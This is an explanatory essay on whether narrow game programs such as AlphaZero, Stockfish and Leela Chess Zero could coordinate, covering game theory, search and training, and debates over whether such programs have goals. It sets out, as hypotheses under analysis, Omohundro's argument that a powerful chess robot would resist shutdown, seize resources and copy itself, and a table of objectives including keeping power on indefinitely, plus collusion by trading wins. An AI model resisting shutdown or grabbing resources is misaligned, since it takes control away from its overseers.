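# Whether narrow AI systems such as game-playing programs would ever coordinate to pursue shared aims

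## What the question asks

Computer programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the chess program Stockfish is far stronger than any grandmaster. Copies of such programs constantly play one another, but none has ever joined forces with another for any purpose beyond the game. People who remark on this usually say either that the programs are not intelligent enough or that they have no desires and so no reason to join forces. A less common explanation is that a program which receives only board positions and can answer only with moves cannot find a partner or do anything with one. Choosing between these explanations requires some terms from AI research and game theory.

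### Systems, objectives and scope

A narrow AI system is one built or trained for a single task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. For example, the large language models behind ChatGPT, which learned from vast quantities of text, can summarise a contract and then write a computer program. The boundary between the two is blurry. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to various other tasks.

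An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. A chess program is an agent whose environment is the board and the opponent. Calling it an agent does not imply that it is conscious. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), however, tends to reserve the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, while acknowledging that the line between an agent and a mere AI system is not always clear.

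Many game programs learn by reinforcement learning: after acting, the program receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that it collects more. In chess the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. The objective is the quantity that training or search maximises, in this case the expected total reward. Every term in that total is zero except the last, so it comes to

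expected reward = P(win) − P(loss).

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a program that wins 60 per cent of its games, draws 30 per cent and loses 10 per cent has an average score of 0.5. Captured pieces and events after the game don't affect this score. Having such an objective is a weaker condition than having a goal, which is an outcome that a system steers toward from many starting points and around obstacles. Researchers disagree about whether chess programs have goals.

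Self-play means training a program by having it play against copies of itself. ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* reports that AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of Go and became the strongest player in the world after 40 days of self-play. Subbarao Kambhampati, the computer scientist whom ASU Now interviewed, still called it narrow AI, because few real-world tasks allow unlimited practice on a perfect simulator. A program trained this way plays against a copy of itself in every training game, so it encounters those copies only as opponents.

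A system's scope is everything it can take as input and everything it can do as output. The chess program Stockfish takes a position and a time limit and outputs a move. Developers can give a general-purpose model a far wider scope by connecting it to tools, such as the memory, computer interface and web browsers that Bengio and colleagues list. Scope is separate from skill. An office assistant built on a language model may play chess badly, but it can send an email, which Stockfish can't do.

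### Three types of game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It sorts situations by how far the players' interests agree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes a range from pure conflict to pure common interest, with a broad middle of mixed motives. A game in which two players, Row and Column, each choose Left or Right at the same time can illustrate all three. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

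Suppose that Row wins a coin from Column if their choices match, and Column wins a coin from Row if they differ.

| Zero-sum | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Left | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Row: Right | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

This is called a zero-sum game because the numbers in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. No cell is better than another for both players, so they have nothing to bargain over, and Row has no reason to believe anything Column announces. Chess and Go have the same structure, with far more choices.

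Now let Row and Column be drivers who meet on a narrow road, each keeping to their own left or their own right.

| Common interest | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here both players have the same number in every cell. The only difficulty is that there are two good solutions and the drivers must choose the same one. Most countries settle this with a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that people follow because everyone expects it. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France, and nobody in either country would gain by switching alone.

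Finally, suppose Row and Column are friends who want to spend the evening together. There is a concert in the hall on the left, which Row prefers, and a boxing match in the hall on the right, which Column prefers.

| Mixed motives | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Left | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: Right | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each would prefer that the other give way, but would give way rather than go out alone. Small changes in payoffs can turn one type of game into another. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of football. Teammates share an interest in winning, but if the club pays each player for every goal he scores, the game has mixed motives, because each player now has a reason to shoot when he should pass.

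DeepMind built a game of this sort for programs, in which players gathered virtual apples and could briefly disable one another with a laser. Fortune (2017) reported that the programs mostly left one another alone while apples were plentiful and began firing when apples ran short. In a different game, where they hunted for shared rewards, they worked together. Programs capable of more complex strategies fired more often in the apple game, however many apples there were, which counts somewhat against the idea that cleverer programs would naturally cooperate.

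Dafoe and colleagues point out that cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict, and that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct two-player, two-choice games when classified by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player will usually give some pair a reason to combine, if only against the third. In a chess tournament, for example, two grandmasters can agree to a quick draw to save their strength for their other opponents, which would make no sense if only that game counted.

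AI research has nonetheless concentrated on the rare case of conflict. Dafoe and colleagues found that when machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cite multi-agent work, around 10 to 15 per cent of those citations are to games of conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. They suggest this may be because two-player zero-sum games are unusually easy to analyse mathematically. Many of the field's most famous programs were built for games that gave them no opportunity to learn how to cooperate.

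### Acting alike, coordinating and sharing an aim

Two copies of Stockfish with the same settings will usually choose the same move in the same position. This is not coordination, because they are the same program and would do so even with no connection between them.

John Searle gave a well-known human version of the case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* uses in discussing what separates a shared activity from a mere collection of individual acts. People scattered about a park all run to the same shelter when it begins to rain. Each runs to keep dry and would have run even if no one else were there. Now suppose that they are dancers whose choreography brings them to the shelter. The movements could look identical from a distance, but each dancer's run now depends on the others'.

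Two or more systems coordinate when they choose actions that fit together because each system's choice depends on what the others do, or on what it predicts they will do. A rough test is to change what one system does and see whether the other changes too. Drivers on a narrow road pass this test, while the distant copies of Stockfish fail it. Dependence alone is not quite enough, since a chess player's reply also depends on the opponent's last move but is meant to spoil the opponent's plans.

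Coordination does not require a shared aim, which is a single outcome that several systems each work toward. Two drivers coordinate by keeping to the same side of the road, even if one is going to work, the other is going to the dentist, and neither cares whether the other arrives.

Sharing an aim does not guarantee coordination either, even when each system is competent. Hammond and colleagues showed this with two versions of GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI. They trained one further on American practice, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian practice, where they pull over to the left. Both had the same task of clearing a path. In simulated road scenes the pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. Researchers call this kind of failure miscoordination. The demonstration is fairly artificial,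 because the experimenters trained the models to follow conflicting rules.

Two chess programs playing each other do not share an aim just because both "want to win", even if a program can want anything. Hammond and colleagues distinguish objectives that are merely symmetric, as when two agents both want a prize that only one can have, from identical preferences over outcomes, as when two teammates win a prize together or not at all. The objectives in chess are symmetric. If program A plays White and program B plays Black, "to win" means a White win for A and a Black win for B. A's objective ranks a White win above a draw and a draw above a Black win, and B's ranks the same results in reverse order.

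A and B would still have different aims if they were identical programs, because the objective in the code amounts to "maximise the result for the side you are playing", and the copies are playing different sides. Two programs share an aim only if somebody scores them on the same outcome. This is easier to arrange with software than with people. Hammond and colleagues observe that even human teammates may care about who scores the winning point, whereas a designer can give several programs the same goal.

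### Three explanations

In *Dark intentions*, an article on AlphaGo Zero, Walsh wrote that the real danger would be AIs with bad intentions and the competence to act on them outside their "normally closed and narrow worlds". These correspond to three explanations, each with its defenders, for why game programs keep to their games: they lack the intentions, they lack the competence, or they are confined to closed worlds.

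**Limited intelligence.** On this view, a chess program only plays chess because it isn't intelligent enough to do anything else. The best-known argument for this view is in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. A chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a sufficiently powerful one would resist being switched off. It would also try to get more computing power and energy, because these would help it achieve its goal, and it would break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro does not discuss alliances between chess robots, but the reasoning extends to them easily enough, since an ally is also a resource. Kambhampati's remarks suggest a different version, in which the programs lack the right kind of intelligence. He regards the ability to work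 together, rather than the ability to play Go, as the true hallmark of human intelligence.

Hill argues in *Whence Machine Volition?* that AlphaGo does not "want" to win, although people say it does. When a printer keeps printing blank pages, nobody concludes that it has a drive to use up all the paper. In her account, a neural network that learns to recognise zebras is code that raises or lowers numerical weights after a comparison, and the will behind it belongs to the programmers. If she is right, a chess program has no goals that an alliance could serve.

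The Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems answered Omohundro in a blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). The post doubts that programs literally have goals, but argues that nothing follows even if they do. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, the game of chess, and that more computing power lets the program search that space better but not leave it. The post allows one exception, for a system with a wider scope. Someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants should not be surprised if it kills its opponent. Loukides, in *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay*, reached a similar view from DeepMind's apple game. He saw no reason for such a program to learn that its universe contains anything besides bits.

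Two hypothetical changes to Stockfish show how these positions differ. The first is to give it a million times the computing power and change nothing else. Omohundro's argument implies that at some level of power it would start to act beyond the board, although his definition already includes "actions in the world", which Responsible Intelligent Systems says a chess program lacks. The scope explanation implies that it would only play better chess. Hill would also expect nothing new, but for a different reason. Distinguishing her view from the scope explanation requires the second change, which is to connect the program to the internet without changing its skill.

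Chess programs combine narrow training, doubtful goals, a tiny scope and a zero-sum game, so studying them alone cannot show much about which of these prevents coordination. Other systems combine these features differently. Five copies of a poker program have played at a table with one human, where two players could in principle gain by cooperating against the rest. Researchers have trained programs in teams that win or lose together. Pricing programs set prices in markets where every seller would profit if all of them charged more. The general-purpose agents that worked together in July 2026 had a far wider scope than any of these. If quite simple programs coordinate in some of these settings, lack of intelligence cannot be the general obstacle, and neither can lack of goals if theirs are as doubtful as a chess program's.

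## Chess and Go programs playing one another

AlphaZero is probably the easiest of the strong game programs to understand, because nearly everything in it except the rules of the game comes from a single training procedure. DeepMind published it in December 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play all three. But Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that plays chess cannot play Go.

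### One move by AlphaZero

AlphaZero receives a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, each eight squares by eight, like the board.

| What the grids record | Number of grids |
|---|---|
| Pieces of the player to move, in each of the last eight positions | 48 |
| Pieces of the opponent, in each of the last eight positions | 48 |
| Repetitions of each of those positions | 16 |
| Colour of the player to move | 1 |
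| Number of moves played so far | 1 |
| Castling rights of both players | 4 |
| Moves since the last capture or pawn move | 1 |

A neural network turns these grids into two outputs. The first is a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (73 ways of moving from each of 64 squares), and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The second is the value, v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the expected result for the player to move, again the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

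These outputs are initial estimates, which AlphaZero refines by building a tree of possible continuations, one simulated line at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks this kind of search into four steps, using the later program MuZero as its example. The program follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined, adds that position to the tree, gets the network's value for it, and carries the value back along the line, updating the average for each move. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, the program also multiplies the value by −1 at each turn. For example, a position worth 0.3 to White is worth −0.3 to Black.

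Wherever the tree branches, the program follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the lines that began with this move, P is the probability the network assigned to the move, and c sets how much the search explores. In the *Chess AI* (2021) version, c rises slowly as the search goes on.

For example, let c be 1, and suppose the search has made 100 visits from the current position, 79 of them to an obvious recapture and 4 to a knight sacrifice. The network gave the recapture a probability of 0.5 and the sacrifice 0.1, and their average values are 0.10 and 0.05. The recapture scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/80, or about 0.16. The sacrifice scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.25. If no other move scores higher, the search visits the sacrifice next, despite its lower average, because it has had so few visits.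 After four more visits with no change in that average, the sacrifice scores just below the recapture, and the search returns to the recapture.

When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most often. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, it had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million positions per move. The only output of each search was a legal move, and the calculation accounted for the opponent only by counting its gains as AlphaZero's losses.

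### The training loop

The network starts with random weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), so its first games are nonsense. It supplies the moves for both sides, running 800 simulations before each one. When the game ends, the rules give a result, z, of 1, 0 or −1. The training procedure then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce this quantity over the positions that came up:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

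The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, and training lowers the value the network gives similar positions. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities, p, get closer to π, the share of search visits each move received. The third term, in which k is a small constant, discourages large weights.

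The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training the network to imitate the search improves the network's own choices, which in turn improves the next search. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games of chess, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. After four hours the program was stronger than Stockfish 8, the version they used for comparison.

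### AlphaGo before it, Stockfish beside it

AlphaZero was the last in a quick succession of DeepMind programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, names each version of AlphaGo separately.

| Program | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
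| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses |

Early versions of AlphaGo relied more on human games. AlphaGo Fan had one network for choosing moves and another for judging positions. The move-choosing network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks and trained without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to games with draws.

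In 2017 Stockfish evaluated a position by adding up weighted scores for features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. This method was crude but fast. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

Stockfish also searched differently, using a method called alpha-beta. Suppose Stockfish, playing White, has found a move that guarantees an advantage of a third of a pawn. It turns to a second move and finds a Black reply that leaves White slightly worse. It can now drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because this reply already makes the second move worse than the first. The shortcut depends on the assumption that Black will choose whatever is worst for White.

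The two traditions have since moved closer. In version 16.1, released in 2024, the Stockfish developers removed the last of the hand-designed evaluation, leaving only neural networks. The team trained these networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. For version 19, released in 2026, the team used a Leela network to rescore every training position.

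Leela was Stockfish's main rival during these years, so one competitor was in effect learning from the other. But people copied the data, and neither program has any input that could carry information about the arrangement. Stockfish plays to beat Leela as it would any other opponent.

The chess program Stockfish won Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ran from January to April 2026, beating a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41. It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

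### What the programs cannot take in or send out

AlphaZero's 119 grids leave out much of what a human player knows during a game, including who the opponent is. A beginner, a world champion and an exact copy of AlphaZero would all produce the same grids if they played the same moves.

The grids don't include earlier games either, since all eight positions come from the game in progress. Millions of past games have shaped the network's weights, but the program cannot look any of them up or find out whether it lost to this opponent yesterday. The grids also don't show the tournament standings, the prize, the computer the program runs on, or what will happen to the program after the game.

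None of the program's input grids carries a message from the other player, and the opponent receives only a move in return. Stockfish has a few more inputs, such as the time limit, but none for messages from its opponent. Stockfish 19 prints an error and shuts down if it receives an invalid position or command.

However, a move can itself be a message. Two people could agree beforehand that an aimless rook move means "let us draw this one", and two programs could in principle use the same code, since each receives the other's moves. The lack of a separate channel for messages is therefore only part of the reason such codes don't develop between programs, and the rest is how the game is scored.

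### Why two opponents have nothing to agree on

Let V(X) be White's expected result under a plan of play X, so that Black's is −V(X). For the players to agree to switch from X to another plan Y, both must do better under Y. White does better only if V(Y) is greater than V(X), and Black only if V(Y) is less than V(X), so no switch can benefit both. The same holds for plans that involve chance, such as tossing a coin to decide who wins, because V is an average over the possible outcomes.

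A draw, for instance, is worth 0 to each side. If White's position is worth 0.2, accepting a draw would lower White's value by 0.2 and raise Black's by the same amount. If the position is exactly level, neither side gains by agreeing.

Any gain one side makes from a draw is an equal loss for the other, even when two programs judge a position so differently that a draw looks better for both. Stockfish might put its own chances at −0.1 while Leela, playing the other side, also puts its own at −0.1. By these estimates, both would benefit from a draw, but at least one estimate must be wrong because the true values add up to zero.

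Strong chess programs often draw with each other, as AlphaZero and Stockfish did in 72 of their 100 games, but these draws don't come from cooperation. Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. If that is right, two programs that both play to win will draw more often as they improve.

Self-play training does not reward a network for going easy on its copy, even though the same network plays both sides and any point one side gave away would go to the other. The training procedure labels each position with the result for the player whose turn it was, not with the two sides' combined result, which is zero in every game.

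If the network had acquired a lenient habit and gave only a 5 per cent probability to a move that wins the opponent's queen, the search would still try the move occasionally. Because the move would have a high average value, the search would then give it most of its visits. Training would raise the move's probability towards its share of visits. The same correction would happen wherever the leniency appeared.

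AlphaGo Zero's training also included a test in which each new version played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. A version that deliberately played weakly against its predecessor would have failed. AlphaZero's designers omitted this test and continually updated a single network, which still reached superhuman strength.

A network could not be lenient only towards copies of itself in any case, because it has no input that distinguishes a copy from another opponent. It can still play well without one. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that superhuman programs for two-player zero-sum games have come from approximating a Nash equilibrium, not from looking for weaknesses in a particular opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors,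 the equilibrium strategy is to pick at random with equal chances, and a player who does so will break even on average against anybody. In any two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on the favoured side. The guarantee does not extend to games with more players.

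### A bargain outside the game

Chess programs sometimes trade wins without any agreement to do so. Top engines now draw so reliably from the normal starting position that tournament organisers start games from openings that favour one side, and have the two programs take turns playing that side. The African Chess Confederation reported from the 2022 championship that the advantage is sometimes so large that each program wins when it has the favoured side. Under the usual scoring of one point for a win and half a point for a draw, each program then scores one point, the same as for two draws.

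Suppose a tournament gives 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, as football leagues do. Players A and B meet twice.

| Results of the two games | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Two draws | 2 | 2 |
| A wins the first, B wins the second | 3 | 3 |

Two evenly matched players who expected to draw would each gain a point by trading wins, and other entrants would fall in the standings as a result. This is collusion, meaning coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of someone outside the group. It is possible because the scoring is no longer zero-sum, since a decisive game is now worth three points in total and a draw only two.

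AlphaZero could not take advantage of this. Its input is one position from one game, with no points table and no sign that a second game is coming. Its value estimate would miss even the part of the gain that lies within a single game. It assigns 0 both to a certain draw and to a position with an even chance of winning or losing, although the draw is worth 1 tournament point and the other position is worth 1.5 on average. A million times the computing power would make the estimate more accurate but would not change what it measures.

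Even if both programs could see the table, A would do better to break the deal after winning the first game. If A draws the second game instead of losing it, A finishes with 4 points and B with 1. To accept the deal, B would need some reason to expect A to lose the second game as agreed, and nothing in a chess program's inputs could provide one.

A developer could train a program on whole tournaments and reward it with tournament points, but changing the reward would not be enough. AlphaZero's search calculates Black's value by reversing the sign of White's, which is wrong once both players can gain from the same game. The AlphaGo Zero paper (Silver et al.) describes its method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games in which nothing is hidden from the players.

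### The same search with a cooperative objective

In a helpmate, a kind of chess problem, Black and White cooperate to reach a position where Black is in checkmate. Black normally moves first, and every move must be legal. The Spectator's *Helpmates* (2026) contrasts the adversarial ordinary game with the choreography of a helpmate.

ChessBase's *Composing chess problems* gives the solution to a famous example that the American puzzle-maker Sam Loyd published in 1860. Black's king steps towards the corner, and White's rook retreats to the far end of the back row. The king steps closer, and White's bishop moves in beside the rook, blocking the rook's line so that the king can legally enter the corner. Once the king is there, the bishop moves away, giving check along a diagonal and uncovering a second check from the rook. Black's queen could have blocked one check but not both. In an ordinary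 game, no competent program playing Black would have moved its king towards that corner.

Programs solve such problems by searching through the same tree of legal moves. Score a line as 1 if it ends with Black in checkmate and 0 if it does not. The two kinds of search then differ in one word:

ordinary chess: the highest score over White's moves of the *lowest* score over Black's replies

helpmate: the highest score over White's moves of the *highest* score over Black's replies

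The alternation continues down the tree. An ordinary search looks for a way for White to force checkmate against every defence, while a helpmate search looks for any series of legal moves that ends in checkmate. The helpmate search can't use the alpha-beta shortcut, which assumes that Black opposes White, but the rules, the board and the moves stay the same.

This has a practical use. Under the laws of chess, a player who runs out of time loses, unless the opponent could not deliver checkmate by any series of legal moves, in which case the game is a draw. *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability* (Ambrona, 2022) presented an algorithm that determines whether such a checkmate is possible and tested it on more than 3 billion games from the website Lichess. The documentation for a later version, CHA-Solver's *chasolver 3.0.0*, reports an average of 33 millionths of a second per position.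 In one of its examples, White had lost on time, but the game should have been a draw because a locked wall of pawns prevented Black from giving checkmate even with White's full cooperation.

Nobody would call this solver more intelligent than Stockfish, which would easily beat it in a normal game if the solver could play one. Ambrona's references include a helpmate solver that Daniel Dugovic added to a modified copy of Stockfish in 2020, so the change does not require a new program.

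A helpmate solver chooses the moves for both sides, so it is one system planning a line rather than two systems coordinating. The Problemist, a magazine for chess problems, notes that human solvers also feel that they control both sets of pieces. But two copies of the solver could easily split the work, with one playing Black, the other playing White, and each looking for the shortest helpmate from the current position. Black's copy plays the first move of the line it finds. White's copy may find a different line of the same length, but after its move there is still a helpmate, one move shorter, for Black's copy to find. Drivers who meet on a narrow road can fail to coordinate because they choose at the same moment, but each copy sees the other's move before choosing its own. The two would reach checkmate together every time, without exchanging messages or having any input that identified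 the other as a partner.

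## Whether a chess program wants to win

A helpmate solver looks for moves that lead to checkmate when both sides cooperate, while Stockfish looks for moves that lead to checkmate when the opponent resists. It is natural to say the two programs want different things. If that is literally true, chess programs have goals, and something other than a lack of goals must explain why they never coordinate.

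### Goals as a way of predicting moves

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) argued that the question of whether a chess computer wants to win has a practical answer. He described three ways an opponent could predict the computer's next move. The opponent could trace the electricity through its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. The opponent could instead follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. Or the opponent could assume that the computer has the goal of winning and information about the position, and work out the best move. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. He thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the instructions, so the intentional stance was a human player's best hope.

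For Dennett, this usefulness is enough to justify attributing a goal. He thought it was misplaced to doubt whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires, since calling them something else would not change any prediction. A repairman can think about the same machine purely as circuits without contradicting the player who thinks about it as an opponent.

His account explains why chess programs differ from the printer in Hill's example. Anything we could predict about the printer by assuming it has a drive to use up paper, we could predict better by assuming it has a fault. But if we assume Stockfish has the goal of winning, we can predict that it will usually capture an undefended queen, and that it will leave the queen alone if taking it would let the opponent checkmate.

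*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) extended this reasoning to programs that play better than any human. People could once predict a chess program's moves from its habits, such as moving its queen too often. As programs improved, this stopped working, and the best prediction people could make was that the program would play whatever move leads to a win. AlphaGo seemed to show the same thing in Go. Professionals expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory, but AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning by any margin, even half a point. Yudkowsky wrote this while AlphaGo was winning its third game against Lee Sedol. After it played strangely and lost the fourth, he added that the loss at least partly invalidated what he had written about Go, though he still thought the argument held for chess.

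One objection is that people attribute goals to a system only because they don't know how it works. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* makes a similar point about intelligence: people tend to stop seeing it in a technique once they understand the technique. Stockfish is a good test of the objection because its code is public and its developers know exactly how the search operates. They still can't name its move in a complicated position without running it, so the goal remains useful for prediction even to people who understand the mechanism. On Dennett's account, though, goals do depend partly on the observer, and someone who could do all of Stockfish's calculations in their head wouldn't need the idea that it wants to win.

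In Dennett's account, a person predicting a chess computer's move takes the rules as given and works out the most rational move within them. He called the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the machine does nothing but play chess. His argument therefore supports attributing a goal within the game to the program, but doesn't address whether it has any others.

### The dispute over Stockfish

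The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour, which it defines as persistently modifying the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. The definition does not require human-like desires or emotions. Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and it changes its plans at once if the opponent blocks them.

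*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects this description. It argues that a program receives no reward for winning once its training is over. That is true, but each turn AlphaZero still searches for moves with a high expected result, so the outcome that training rewarded remains part of the calculation. The post also claims that a chess program doesn't know that successive boards belong to the same game. This is wrong about AlphaZero, whose input includes the last eight positions.

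The post is more convincing about what chess programs don't do. If the opponent makes an illegal move, the program neither claims a win nor cheats in return. It doesn't set traps for weaker players or look for more games to win. The poster argues that deeper networks and longer training would not change this, because training never rewards such behaviour.

The poster agrees that, within legal chess, a program maximises winning or something close to it. The poster's main argument is that training on chess can't determine which objective the program has more generally, because many objectives lead to the same moves on a chessboard but to different behaviour everywhere else.

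| Objective | Given a chess position | Given control of the computer's power |
|---|---|---|
| Win this game | Plays the strongest move | Keeps the power on until the game ends |
| Win this game, then find more games to win | Plays the strongest move | Keeps the power on indefinitely |
| Choose strong moves, with no preference about anything else | Plays the strongest move | Has no reason to do anything |
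| Win this game, unless it can be switched off first | Plays the strongest move | Turns the power off |

Training on chess games tests only the middle column, so it gives no reason to favour one row over another. Stockfish has no such control, so the last column doesn't describe even a hidden fact about it. Somebody would have to build a different program to fill that column in. The poster adds that any part of a network devoted to the real world would be wasted, since it could have been used for chess.

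A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied in the comments that chess programs do pursue goals, and are safe "because they're not very general". They have so few possible outputs, a few thousand conceivable moves in AlphaZero's case, that a person could list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous. Nobody could do this for a system that can write any text or run any command.

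The poster answered that the narrowness of the training mattered, not the number of outputs. A language model can output almost anything, but the poster expected that training one to play excellent chess would not make it want to win, or even want to play. Stockfish cannot settle this disagreement because it has both narrow training and few outputs.

The two sides agree about how Stockfish behaves, but they disagree partly about what "goal" means. For the poster, a goal must have a simple description that still predicts the system's behaviour in the wider world, while MIRI accepts that a program's world can be just a chessboard. Whichever usage is better, an objective that covers only legal moves gives a program no reason to seek a partner outside the game.

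### Steering around obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI proposes a test that depends only on a system's behavior. He counts an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

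Soares thinks chess programs behave to some extent as if they want to win, since winning however the opponent moves means steering the board toward checkmate. It is less clear whether they would behave this way when faced with a wider range of obstacles.

| Obstacle | What Stockfish does |
|---|---|
| The opponent plays a bizarre opening | Searches from the new position |
| The opponent blocks its attack | Searches again, often finding a different plan |
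| Someone removes one of its rooks between moves | Plays on as well as it can without the rook |
| The operator stops passing its moves to the opponent | Nothing |
| Someone closes the program | Nothing |

The missing rook is an intermediate case. Stockfish plays on as it would from any bad position, but it doesn't object or try to get the rook back. It can do nothing about the last two obstacles, although a child could think of something to do about either. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree, and by his test Stockfish wants to win very strongly when faced with one class of obstacles and not at all when faced with the rest.

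He also claims that a system can end up pursuing something other than what its training selected for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. They came to want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as good food and company. A chess program might similarly have acquired preferences that usually go along with winning, though checking this requires examining its internal workings.

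### What researchers have found inside a chess network

Several groups of researchers have studied Leela Chess Zero's neural network without its search. The network evaluates each position only once, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess, higher than almost all human players there. The researchers wanted to know whether it plays this well by recognising patterns or by working out what will happen next.

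In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White offers a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the numbers for the square where the rook will later land should affect its choice of the knight move.

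To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered the network's choice. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered puzzle. When they did this to the landing square of the player's second move (the rook's square in the example), the effect at one layer was typically large enough to cut a 50 per cent probability of the correct first move to 13 per cent. Squares unrelated to the first move, the future move or the altered piece had much smaller effects.

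Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple model to read the future move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights. These results come from difficult puzzles with a single best line, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position or that it compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

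A network can look ahead without acting on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped at each of its layers. They found 8,648 puzzles where stopping at an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. The correct solution usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. In 97 per cent of these cases, the network's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

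Sandmann and colleagues traced the problem to the last layers, which increasingly favour safe play. When they pushed the network away from this bias, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. Safe moves are usually good, so the bias would have helped in most training games. But in these puzzles it works against winning, much as one would expect from Soares's argument.

The complete Leela program probably pursues winning more consistently than its network alone, because the search can overrule the network's initial assessment when it is bad. "It plays whatever wins" therefore describes Leela with its search better than it describes the network alone. In both cases, the future that researchers found represented in the network consists of pieces and squares.

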